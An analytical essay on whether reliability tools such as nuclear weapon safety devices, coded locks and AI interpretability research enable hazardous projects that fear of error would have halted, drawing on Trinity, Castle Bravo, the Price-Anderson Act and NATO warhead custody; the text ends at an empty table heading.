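# Do reliability tools enable hazardous projects that fear of error would have stopped?

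## Fear of error as a brake on dangerous projects

A *hazardous project* is a programme that could do great harm by accident, by its intended use, or both. Examples include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, some experiments on pathogens, and some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and smaller groups have sometimes halted, delayed or refused such projects because they feared an accident. *Fear of error* is this reluctance to start or continue a project because it might fail in a harmful way. A *reliability tool* is any device, calculation, test or method that makes harmful failures rarer or easier to predict. Examples include coded locks on warheads and methods for explaining an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

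If a project would have gone ahead anyway, a reliability tool saves lives. But if only fear of error was holding the project back, a good enough tool gives the builder a reason to begin, and outsiders face a project that is fairly safe but that they would otherwise not have faced at all. A *marginal project* is one that fear of error is holding back and that would go ahead with a better tool. The idea is related to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act safer, though here the choice is whether to act at all.

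Writers have presented the idea as both a warning and a selling point. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare safety work on AI to giving chalk to a rock climber who is bound to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. They exempt sterile surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists and locked front doors, since these do not obviously make anything more dangerous later on. Their argument assumes that failure is certain eventually, whereas the claim about marginal projects requires only that a tool persuaded a builder who had been holding back. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* counts the same effect as a benefit. It argues that research into the inner workings of AI systems could "enable wider AI adoption", and cites a 2021 warning from a US national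 commission that leaders will not adopt, and Congress will not fund, systems that behave unpredictably.

### Telling fear of error from other brakes

Many dangerous projects never happen for reasons unrelated to accidents. Fear of error is what stops a project only if the project would go ahead once the chance of an accident fell to zero. A group that lacks the skill to grow a pathogen would still lack it, and a government without the money for a missile still couldn't afford one. A scientist with a moral objection to killing civilians is unlikely to support a weapon that kills them reliably, and a government that fears retaliation is worried about what happens when its weapon works. Laws are harder to classify, because a legislature may forbid a project on moral grounds or because legislators fear an accident. A reliability tool would weaken the reason for the ban only in the second case.

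Fear of a dud is different, because a shell that fails to explode may waste money without hurting anyone. A tool that prevents duds makes the weapon more effective.

The main brake on dangerous projects can also change. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington security think tank, describes lack of capability as the main limit so far on AI in national security, and predicts that as models improve "the binding constraint will become trust". If so, a reliability tool that enables no dangerous projects while capability is the main limit may enable many later. The paper also quotes a January 2026 US Department of Defense strategy, according to which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means that a system pursues the objectives its makers intended). Officials who act on that view may well fear errors, but the fear is not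 stopping them, so a better tool would mostly prevent accidents, as its makers hope.

### Three kinds of harm

An accident can hurt the builder or other people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. The definition would also fit accidents at a reactor or a laboratory. The remaining kind of harm is what the builder intends, such as a bomb destroying a city as planned.

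A reliability tool reduces accidents, which harm both builders and bystanders, but it does nothing to prevent intended harm and may increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue this in *Misalignment or misuse?* for hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. Nobody could use such a system to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably did what its operators wanted, so misuse on that scale requires considerable success at alignment. They do not conclude that unreliable AI is preferable, since they expect catastrophe from it too, and they hold that some ways of aligning AI need not raise the risk of misuse. Older weapons also depend on reliability, since a commander gets little use from a weapon that is as likely to kill its crew as the enemy.

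### The builder's decision

Let B be the benefit the builder expects from the project, after ordinary costs. Let p be the chance of an accident and L the loss that the accident would inflict on the builder. A builder who cares only about expected gains proceeds if

B > p × L.

This rule counts outsiders' losses only to the extent that law, reputation or conscience turns them into losses for the builder. Anything that raises B or lowers L can also get a project moving, even without a reliability tool. Rivalry raises B because standing still while a competitor advances leaves the builder worse off, and formal models of technology races start from this idea.

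American nuclear power shows that lowering L can help a hazardous industry get started. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and operate reactors, but they hesitated. Chief Justice Burger wrote in the US Supreme Court's 1978 *Duke Power* opinion that at hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and their suppliers had "expressed a categorical unwillingness to participate" unless Congress limited their liability. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what the industry would have to pay the public after an accident. The cap did not make a meltdown less likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calls the limits "crucial in establishing" the commercial industry and reports that the industry still regards them as a precondition for building new reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and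 Disaster Relief* says more mildly that the cap "helped encourage private investment".

This is good but imperfect evidence that fear of an accident can hold up a whole industry, because companies that want protection from Congress have good reason to sound reluctant. The law's defenders also argued in *Duke Power* that without the Act the government would have built the plants itself. Burger set this argument aside because the Court was asking about the plants that private companies in fact ran, but it matters when asking what the Act caused. If the government would have built the plants, the liability cap changed who owned the reactors but perhaps not how many there were.

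The nuclear case also shows how far the builder's loss can fall short of everyone else's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the whole American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three reactors. Each owner's payment into the shared fund is capped at about $166 million per reactor for each incident. A lower court had complained that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among owners. Burger answered that licensing remained as strict as before and that the utility itself "would suffer perhaps the largest damages". His answer explains why L stays above zero, but L is still far smaller than the neighbours' losses.

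### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an accident causes a loss of 100 to the builder and 400 to outsiders, while the project's intended use causes outsiders a loss of 60. A new tool cuts the chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.05, so the builder's expected loss, p × L, falls from 20 to 5. One such project has a benefit of 10 to its builder, and another has a benefit of 30.

| Builder's benefit | Outsiders' expected harm before the tool (p = 0.2) | Outsiders' expected harm after the tool (p = 0.05) | Change |
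|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10 | 0 (the project does not run) | 20 from accidents + 60 intended = 80 | +80 |
| B = 30 | 80 from accidents + 60 intended = 140 | 20 from accidents + 60 intended = 80 | −60 |

The first project is marginal because it goes ahead only with the tool. Outsiders who faced no harm from it now face an expected harm of 80. The second would have gone ahead anyway, so its neighbours only benefit from the tool, which cuts their expected accident harm from 80 to 20. The marginal projects are those with a benefit between 5 and 20, since projects below 5 don't go ahead even with the tool and projects above 20 would go ahead without it.

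In a population that mixes the two projects, let m be the marginal share. The tool adds 80 × m of expected harm and removes 60 × (1 − m). The two amounts are equal when m = 60/140, so the tool does net harm only if more than about 43% of the projects were marginal. One released project in ten is far below that threshold.

The break-even share depends on the assumptions, though less than one might expect. A perfect tool, which brought p to zero, would raise it only to 80/140, or 57%, because the intended harm of 60 would remain. If the builders' gains count as well as the outsiders' losses, the original tool breaks even at exactly half. A liability cap is a worse way to enable a project than a safety device. Cutting L from 100 to 40 would get the B = 10 project started at the old accident rate, since 0.2 × 40 is 8, and outsiders would then face an expected harm of 140 instead of the 80 they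 would face with the safety device.

The purpose of the project can reverse the verdict. If the project is not intended to harm anyone and brings outsiders benefits worth 100, as its supporters might say of a power station, then allowing it to proceed with an expected accident harm of 20 leaves outsiders 80 better off. In that case the tool is not harmful, however large the share of marginal projects, because fear of error was depriving the public of something worth having. Whether reliability tools are dangerous therefore depends on which projects fear of error was holding back.

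All this assumes that the builder's estimate of p is correct. The rule depends on what the builder believes, and beliefs about new technology change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear forces, describes a life cycle in which users at first trust a technology more than it deserves, later trust it less than it deserves (a "trust gap"), and eventually judge it about right. The worst tool is a test that gives false comfort in the first stage. If the builder believes that p is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the builder starts the marginal project and outsiders bear the full 140, while the projects already running become no safer. During a trust gap, an accurate test only reduces the builder's fear to the level the facts justify.

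### When nobody knows the odds

Often the builder has no firm figure for p, and an unknown chance can deter people more than a known one. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a bet with a $100 prize for drawing a chosen colour from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people preferred the first urn whether they were betting on red or on black, although the second cannot be the worse bet for both colours.

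Economists call the dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg suggested that a cautious person facing such odds weighs two expected results, one based on the best estimate of the odds and the other on the worst estimate that still seems reasonable. The person gives the first result more weight when the best estimate deserves more confidence. Ellsberg listed the results of research and development among the things likely to seem ambiguous. He noted that his rule would steer people away from "ambiguous ventures" and towards "known risks", even high ones.

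Under this rule, a tool that only predicts failures can lead the builder to start the B = 10 project without preventing any failures. Suppose the builder's best estimate of p is 0.08, but anything up to 0.2 is still reasonable. The project is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on the best estimate and 10 − 20 = −10 on the worst. With equal weight on each, the result is −4, so the builder doesn't go ahead. The project would look worthwhile only if the best estimate had a weight above five-sixths. If a test then establishes that p is 0.08, the builder goes ahead and outsiders face an expected harm of 92, though the device is exactly as likely to fail as before. A test can also stop a project. If it had put p at 0.15, a bolder builder who had already started would have had reason to quit.

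The strength of the effect outside the seminar room is less certain. Ellsberg said he gathered his answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and a small minority of his respondents preferred the unknown urn. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve later reported experiments with similar bets, in which they found ambiguity aversion to be only a secondary phenomenon.

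Even insurers, whose business is taking on risk, have been reluctant to cover AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* lists AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the firms that asked US regulators for permission to exclude such risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, another insurer, Mosaic, called the outputs of large language models "a black box", too unpredictable for ordinary underwriting. The insurers also feared claims running into billions, so the size of the possible losses deterred them as well as their unknown likelihood. Armed forces show a similar hesitation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military, but adds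 that states which doubt their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack may accept more risk.

To show that a reliability tool caused a dangerous project to go ahead, one has to answer three questions. First, would the project have gone ahead earlier if not for the fear of an accident? Second, did a tool remove that fear, or did the builder find a larger benefit, shed the liability, or decide to accept the risk? Third, did the project run, did it hurt anyone by accident or by design, and would somebody else have built it anyway?

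## The 1945 atomic test and the calculation that cleared it

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, went ahead after physicists had calculated that a bomb would not burn up the atmosphere. The question arose in the summer of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how to build a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, might become hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, or join together. Fusion also releases energy, and air consists almost entirely of light nuclei, so the explosion might set the atmosphere burning.

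The liability figures showed that reactor owners would pay for only part of the damage from a meltdown, but the people who built the 1945 bomb would have died with everyone else if the calculation had been wrong. If fear of error ever stops a project, it should have had a good chance of stopping this one.

### Why the air does not burn

Nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires an extremely hot gas. Each fusion heats the gas further. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and most of the X-rays escape. The burning can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to radiation; otherwise the layer cools and the burning stops.

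Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to physicists including Bethe, an authority on fusion. Bethe doubted the danger from the start. Teller later gave the full calculation to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled Konopinski showing that it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire.

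The fullest surviving version is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the two rates by means of a safety factor:

S = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second.

The fire dies out wherever S is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), close to the most that any of the possible reactions could yield, and that all this energy would stay where it was released. Even so, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", according to their summary, which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a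 Nuclear Weapon*.

The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, with S falling to about 1.6 at a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. The paper calls this disquieting. But to reach that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 60 metres in radius. By the paper's estimate, this would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of material, with all of the energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy, which would cool the air further. Physicists call these collisions Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, who appears below as the man most worried about the fire.

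Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning", and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread catastrophic contamination around the world. They wanted more work done because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting an ocean would require about twenty times the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) that seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

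LA-602 cannot be the document that cleared Trinity, because it is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) wrongly dates it to six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the question in 1943, though a historian who looked for it found only references to it. The wartime argument was probably similar but rested on less evidence. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the old uncertainty look larger than the new one.

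### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Oppenheimer brought the problem to Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled deciding that the bombs must never be made unless the theorists could show firmly that they would not explode the air or the sea. He gave no number in the memoir, but one appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

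As a rule for a wartime builder this is less reckless than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. (The sum leaves out everyone who would never have been born.)

Probably nobody applied such a rule, though. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, used the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe replied there the following year that nobody had ever found such a probability, because ignition was impossible. The form of the calculation supports him. LA-602 gives a ratio of losses to gains, and turning a ratio of 1.6 into a probability requires an estimate of how likely the inputs are to be wrong, and by how much. No such estimate has come to light. It is also suspicious that the answer fell just under the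 limit. Buck was writing fourteen years after the test, from a conversation about events three years before it, and Compton's own book describes a demand for certainty rather than the threshold in her article. Perhaps he used three in a million to mean "negligible" because he was speaking to someone who was not a physicist.

### Whether anyone would have stopped

According to Compton's memoir, for a while in 1942 the project's leaders would have given it up if the theorists had been unable to reassure them. They may not have followed through, however, and there is no sign that anyone halted work while the theorists calculated. The first reactor ran in Chicago that December, and Los Alamos opened the following spring. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the bet with the two urns, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he knew of no evidence that the scientists ever put the question to the civilian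 authorities.

According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that physicists could do more calculations and tests, and he and his colleagues stayed worried until Trinity was over. This is hard to reconcile with Bethe's recollection. It fits a little better with that of James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, who briefly thought when he saw the flash that the atmosphere had caught fire. But Conant also remembered people joking about the possibility a few minutes earlier, which suggests that few of them took it seriously by then.

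Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. This uncertainty explains the preference well in 1942, but not in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. The project continued, with the United States still at war with Japan and about two billion dollars already spent.

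The German programme raised the same fear, without the same reassurance. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Yet Speer's stated reason for abandoning the bomb project in 1942 was that it would take years and come too late for the war, so there too something other than fear of error decided the matter.

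So the calculation probably removed a real objection at the start, but that objection was unlikely to have stopped the project for three more years. If the answer had been inconclusive, the theorists would most likely have kept calculating while the engineers kept building. But if the calculation had clearly shown that the air would burn, no rival or war could have justified the test. The calculation could therefore have stopped the bomb, which is a strong reason to want such checks even if they usually clear the project.

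### Castle Bravo

To *clear* a test is to judge from evidence that it is safe enough to run. Whether it is safe depends on the device and its surroundings, not on the judgement. Trinity was cleared, and it was also safe from igniting the atmosphere. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb that it had cleared based on a wrong prediction.

The designers of the Castle Bravo device expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced about 15. Its fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium's two common forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction, but they thought the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, was nearly inert. A fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 into helium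 and tritium, and leaves a neutron free to strike something else. The bomb therefore had far more fuel than its designers thought, and the extra fusion released extra neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's crew died that September. The fallout reached them partly because of the wind, but the planners had also drawn the danger zone for a much smaller bomb. In a mailing-list post, Clark (2001) retells a story from Bernard O'Keefe, who worked on most of the American tests. In the story, observers fifty miles away, who had seen many explosions, thought for a few seconds that this one had set the air alight.

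The wrong prediction does not seem to have decided whether the project went ahead. The United States wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and a correct forecast of 15 megatons would probably have led the planners to move people and ships farther away, and perhaps to wait for a better wind. The harm came from precautions based on the wrong forecast. A reliability tool can therefore cause harm even in a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and the simple rule with one p for each project does not account for this.

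Why did one calculation hold and the other fail? Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for an upper limit, so they could be ignorant of the true reaction rate as long as they set it too high. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate, and they left out a reaction. An upper limit can fail in that way too, which is why the remark in LA-602 about another mode of burning is the most important of its reservations. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have written the general point as a formula:

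P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster when there is a mistake is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A builder who wants to know the actual risk should therefore spend more effort on having other people check the calculation for mistakes than on refining it.

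### Doing without explosions

After 1992 the United States used prediction to avoid explosions, whereas in the earlier cases prediction had allowed an explosion to go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that the country had, by its own count, carried out 1,054 tests since 1945, and that Congress began a programme in 1990 to compensate some of the people whose health the testing may have damaged. In 1992 Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on underground tests. The last test, Divider, took place that September, 1,400 feet beneath the Nevada desert.

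The tests had served partly to show that the weapons worked. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which dates from 1993, replaced them as a source of confidence. Scientists examine ageing warheads, model their behaviour on supercomputers and check the models against records of the old explosions. They also run subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess the stockpile and report through their departments to the president and Congress. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996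 that the country has no scientific, technical or military need for explosive tests.

The moratorium came before stewardship, which made it easier to keep. Much of the worry that stewardship relieves is fear of a dud rather than fear of error, although the yearly assessments cover safety as well as performance. A government that doubted its warheads would more likely have resumed testing than scrapped them. Even for someone who regards the warheads themselves as the hazard, this weakens the objection that the programme keeps a dangerous arsenal in service.

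The confidence has limits similar to those seen with Bravo, because models are most trustworthy for designs close to ones that have already been exploded. A 2012 National Research Council study, cited in an analysis from Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that the United States, Russia and China would be unlikely to field new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several multi-kiloton explosions. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts worry new American warhead designs could lead to demands for tests.

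### American testing policy in late 2026

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would involve only "noncritical explosions" (Madhani, 2025, *Trump's nuclear weapons tests will involve 'noncritical explosions,' not atomic blasts*). Trump argued that tests were needed to establish reliability, because without them "you don't really know how they're gonna work" (quoted by AIP, the American Institute of Physics's news service). The people responsible for assessing the weapons had just disagreed with him in their latest certification of the stockpile, which the Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out was only a few weeks old.

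Since then the administration's case has rested mainly on rivalry. In February 2026 officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that the United States "will return to testing" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China denied the charge. The organisation that monitors the test ban treaty had recorded two very small tremors on the day of the alleged test, but they were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of explosive power at which its network can identify a nuclear test. The Hoover Institution analysis found no American official who had given a technical reason to resume testing. That is true of the administration's formal case, leaving aside the president's own remark.

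The law would do little to stop a test. The 1992 ban lapses if a foreign state tests after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that stewardship could replace tests. In June 2026, *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Vasquez, 2026) proposed a ban on any underground test that Congress had not specifically authorised. The Congressional Research Service puts the time from a presidential order to a test at 24 to 36 months. It attributes the delay more to environmental, health and safety rules than to engineering, though a president could waive those rules by declaring an emergency.

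Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported that in August Yeaw was still arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparations to resume testing. In a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said the US government had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year but, in his view, was still exploring its options. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains US warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small tests. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. When Kimball spoke again for the Arms Control Association on 9 October,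 nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia, and the American moratorium still held, though the president had openly threatened to end it.

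## Nuclear weapon safety devices, at home and abroad

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the south-eastern coast of Spain, and seven airmen died. One of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs sank in the Mediterranean, where the US Navy spent eighty days finding and raising it. The other three hit the ground, where the conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over fields and houses, but did not cause a nuclear explosion. On 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to abandon it near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One man died, and the conventional explosive in its four bombs went off and spread plutonium across the sea ice.

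Both aircraft were on a standing patrol. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, kept some armed bombers in the air at all hours so that a surprise Soviet attack could not catch the whole force on the ground. It stopped the routine flights almost immediately after Thule.

Fear of error clearly contributed to this, but the flights had been losing their purpose for years. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tried to end them in 1966, because missiles could now retaliate without the bombers and new radars would give warning of an attack. Strategic Air Command resisted, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. In the builder's rule, B had shrunk so far that one more accident was enough to end the flights. Later events support this reading. Over the next two decades American engineers made bombs much less likely to go off in a crash, yet the patrols never resumed,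 although loaded bombers stood ready beside runways until 1991. If fear of an accident had been the only reason the patrols stopped, they should have resumed once the bombs were safer.

### What the devices do

In a nuclear weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. A full nuclear explosion occurs only if the explosive squeezes the core evenly, which requires it to go off in the designed pattern. A crash or a bullet would most likely set it off at one point. *One-point safety* is the requirement that the weapon give almost no nuclear yield when that happens. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the yield will exceed that of four pounds of TNT. The bombs at Palomares and Thule behaved as this standard requires.

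One-point safety does not help if an accident sends current to the detonators and fires them as designed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia's engineers responded by isolating the firing circuits behind a barrier against stray electricity. The barrier opens only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In a fire, other essential parts fail early, so the weapon is inoperable before the barrier fails.

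*Insensitive explosives* are very hard to set off by fire or impact, so a bomb containing them would probably have broken apart at Palomares without scattering its plutonium core. But they deliver less energy for their weight. In the 1980s the US Navy declined to use them in the main warhead for its new Trident missile, because heavier warheads would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

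A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents people from arming a weapon without authorisation. It guards against a deranged officer, a mutinous unit, or an ally who seizes the weapon. These are not accidents in the ordinary sense, but each is a harmful failure of the owning government's control over the weapon, so reluctance to deploy because of them counts as fear of error.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic matters, set numerical limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion before a weapon receives its arming signal. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's life. In an accident it must not exceed one in a million. If all of the roughly 30,000 warheads the United States then had met the first limit, the chance that any would explode in normal conditions during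 their service lives would have been at most about 3 in 100,000. The risk allowed in a single crash is a thousand times the risk allowed over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, so the total risk depends heavily on the number of crashes.

These figures limit how far risk compensation could go. Suppose an older bomb had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash, and a new one meets the limit of one in a million. Commanders who trusted the new bomb would have to crash a thousand times as often to restore the original danger, and no air force has enough aircraft for that. But Walske's limits cover only nuclear explosions, not the spread of plutonium, so the accidents at Palomares and Thule would both have met them. If a bomb meets the limits but still contains ordinary explosive that can scatter plutonium in a crash, twice as many flights can be expected to contaminate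 twice as many places.

Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion failure rate by experiment, so engineers multiply the failure rates of separate barriers. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents, both should fail together once in a million. That holds only if they fail independently, and a fire hot enough to ruin one may well ruin the other.

### American weapons on allied bases

The locks are the best test, of all these devices, of whether a reliability tool enabled a hazardous project, because the US government did hold back a deployment for a time. Since the 1950s, the United States had been placing nuclear warheads in Western Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. The allies owned the aircraft and missiles, but American law forbade giving them possession of the warheads, which American soldiers were supposed to keep until the president released them.

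Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy doubted that things worked this way. Ramey recalled in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the committee questioned officials in a closed session on 2 February 1960, that a New York newspaper ran a well-informed story the next morning, and that the president had to discuss custody of the weapons in public that same day. That November and December, members toured the bases. On one runway they found allied fighters loaded with American bombs and a lone young American sentry with a rifle. At another base, the link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

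In September 1962, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) heard evidence from General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Chet Holifield, who led the committee, described the trip at the hearing. He said the Americans had, "for all practical purposes", turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage, spying and what he called a colonel's revolt. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had joined the trip as an adviser, suggested an electronic lock with an American holding the master control, and the weapons laboratories began work on one.

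After John F. Kennedy became president on 20 January 1961, the United States sent almost no further warheads to allied forces for about fifteen months. In April 1962 the Pentagon asked him to resume sending them, and on 1 May his officials explained the decision to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the minutes, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), allied forces had about 500 warheads and would get roughly another thousand: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. The total would reach about 1,580 by July.

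On 6 June Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, American as well as allied. The White House's order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), includes a memorandum in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, ranked four aims for the locks by difficulty. The easiest was to stop one deranged person, followed by satisfying the law on American control, preventing troops, American or allied, from firing without permission during a crisis or a battle, and making a captured weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would "certainly deter" troops from unauthorised use, but that captors with enough time could get past them unless the weapon destroyed itself. He priced five programmes, the smallest of which covered only Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy chose the largest,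 at about $23 million, with completion expected in August 1964.

### The military's objections

The Joint Chiefs disliked the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons from the start. In July 1961, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted by OpEdNews, they reported that the custody and control of the weapons were satisfactory and needed no change. John Pender, a State Department official who read their paper, felt that units in the field would fire when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. Pender also had some doubts about the locks because they could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, but he granted that they "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure".

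By September 1962 Lemnitzer accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but he objected to them on weapons in purely American hands. He argued that a nuclear war would wreck communications, and that if the headquarters holding the codes was destroyed, American troops would be left with weapons they couldn't use. He said a hurried device could leave them "disarmed in effect". Holifield agreed with him about weapons on American ships. The committee had wanted protection from saboteurs and from seizure on foreign soil, and thought the president's order went too far.

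Wiesner answered these fears of a dud by pointing out that the government did not have to keep the combination at a distant headquarters. If circumstances required, the American officer guarding the weapon could hold it himself, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock. But the lock would then offer no protection against that officer. Bruce Blair, who had served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whichever account is right, a reliability tool reduces risk only if the people who operate it want it to.

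### Whether the locks kept the weapons in Europe

The case that they did rests on the order of events. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, writes that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the weapons' security and stopped the shipments "until plans to install PALs on the weapons were in the works". As a condition of resuming them, Kennedy also required that fitting the Jupiters with locks have top priority. After that, the number of weapons rose steeply.

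| Date | Weapons counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
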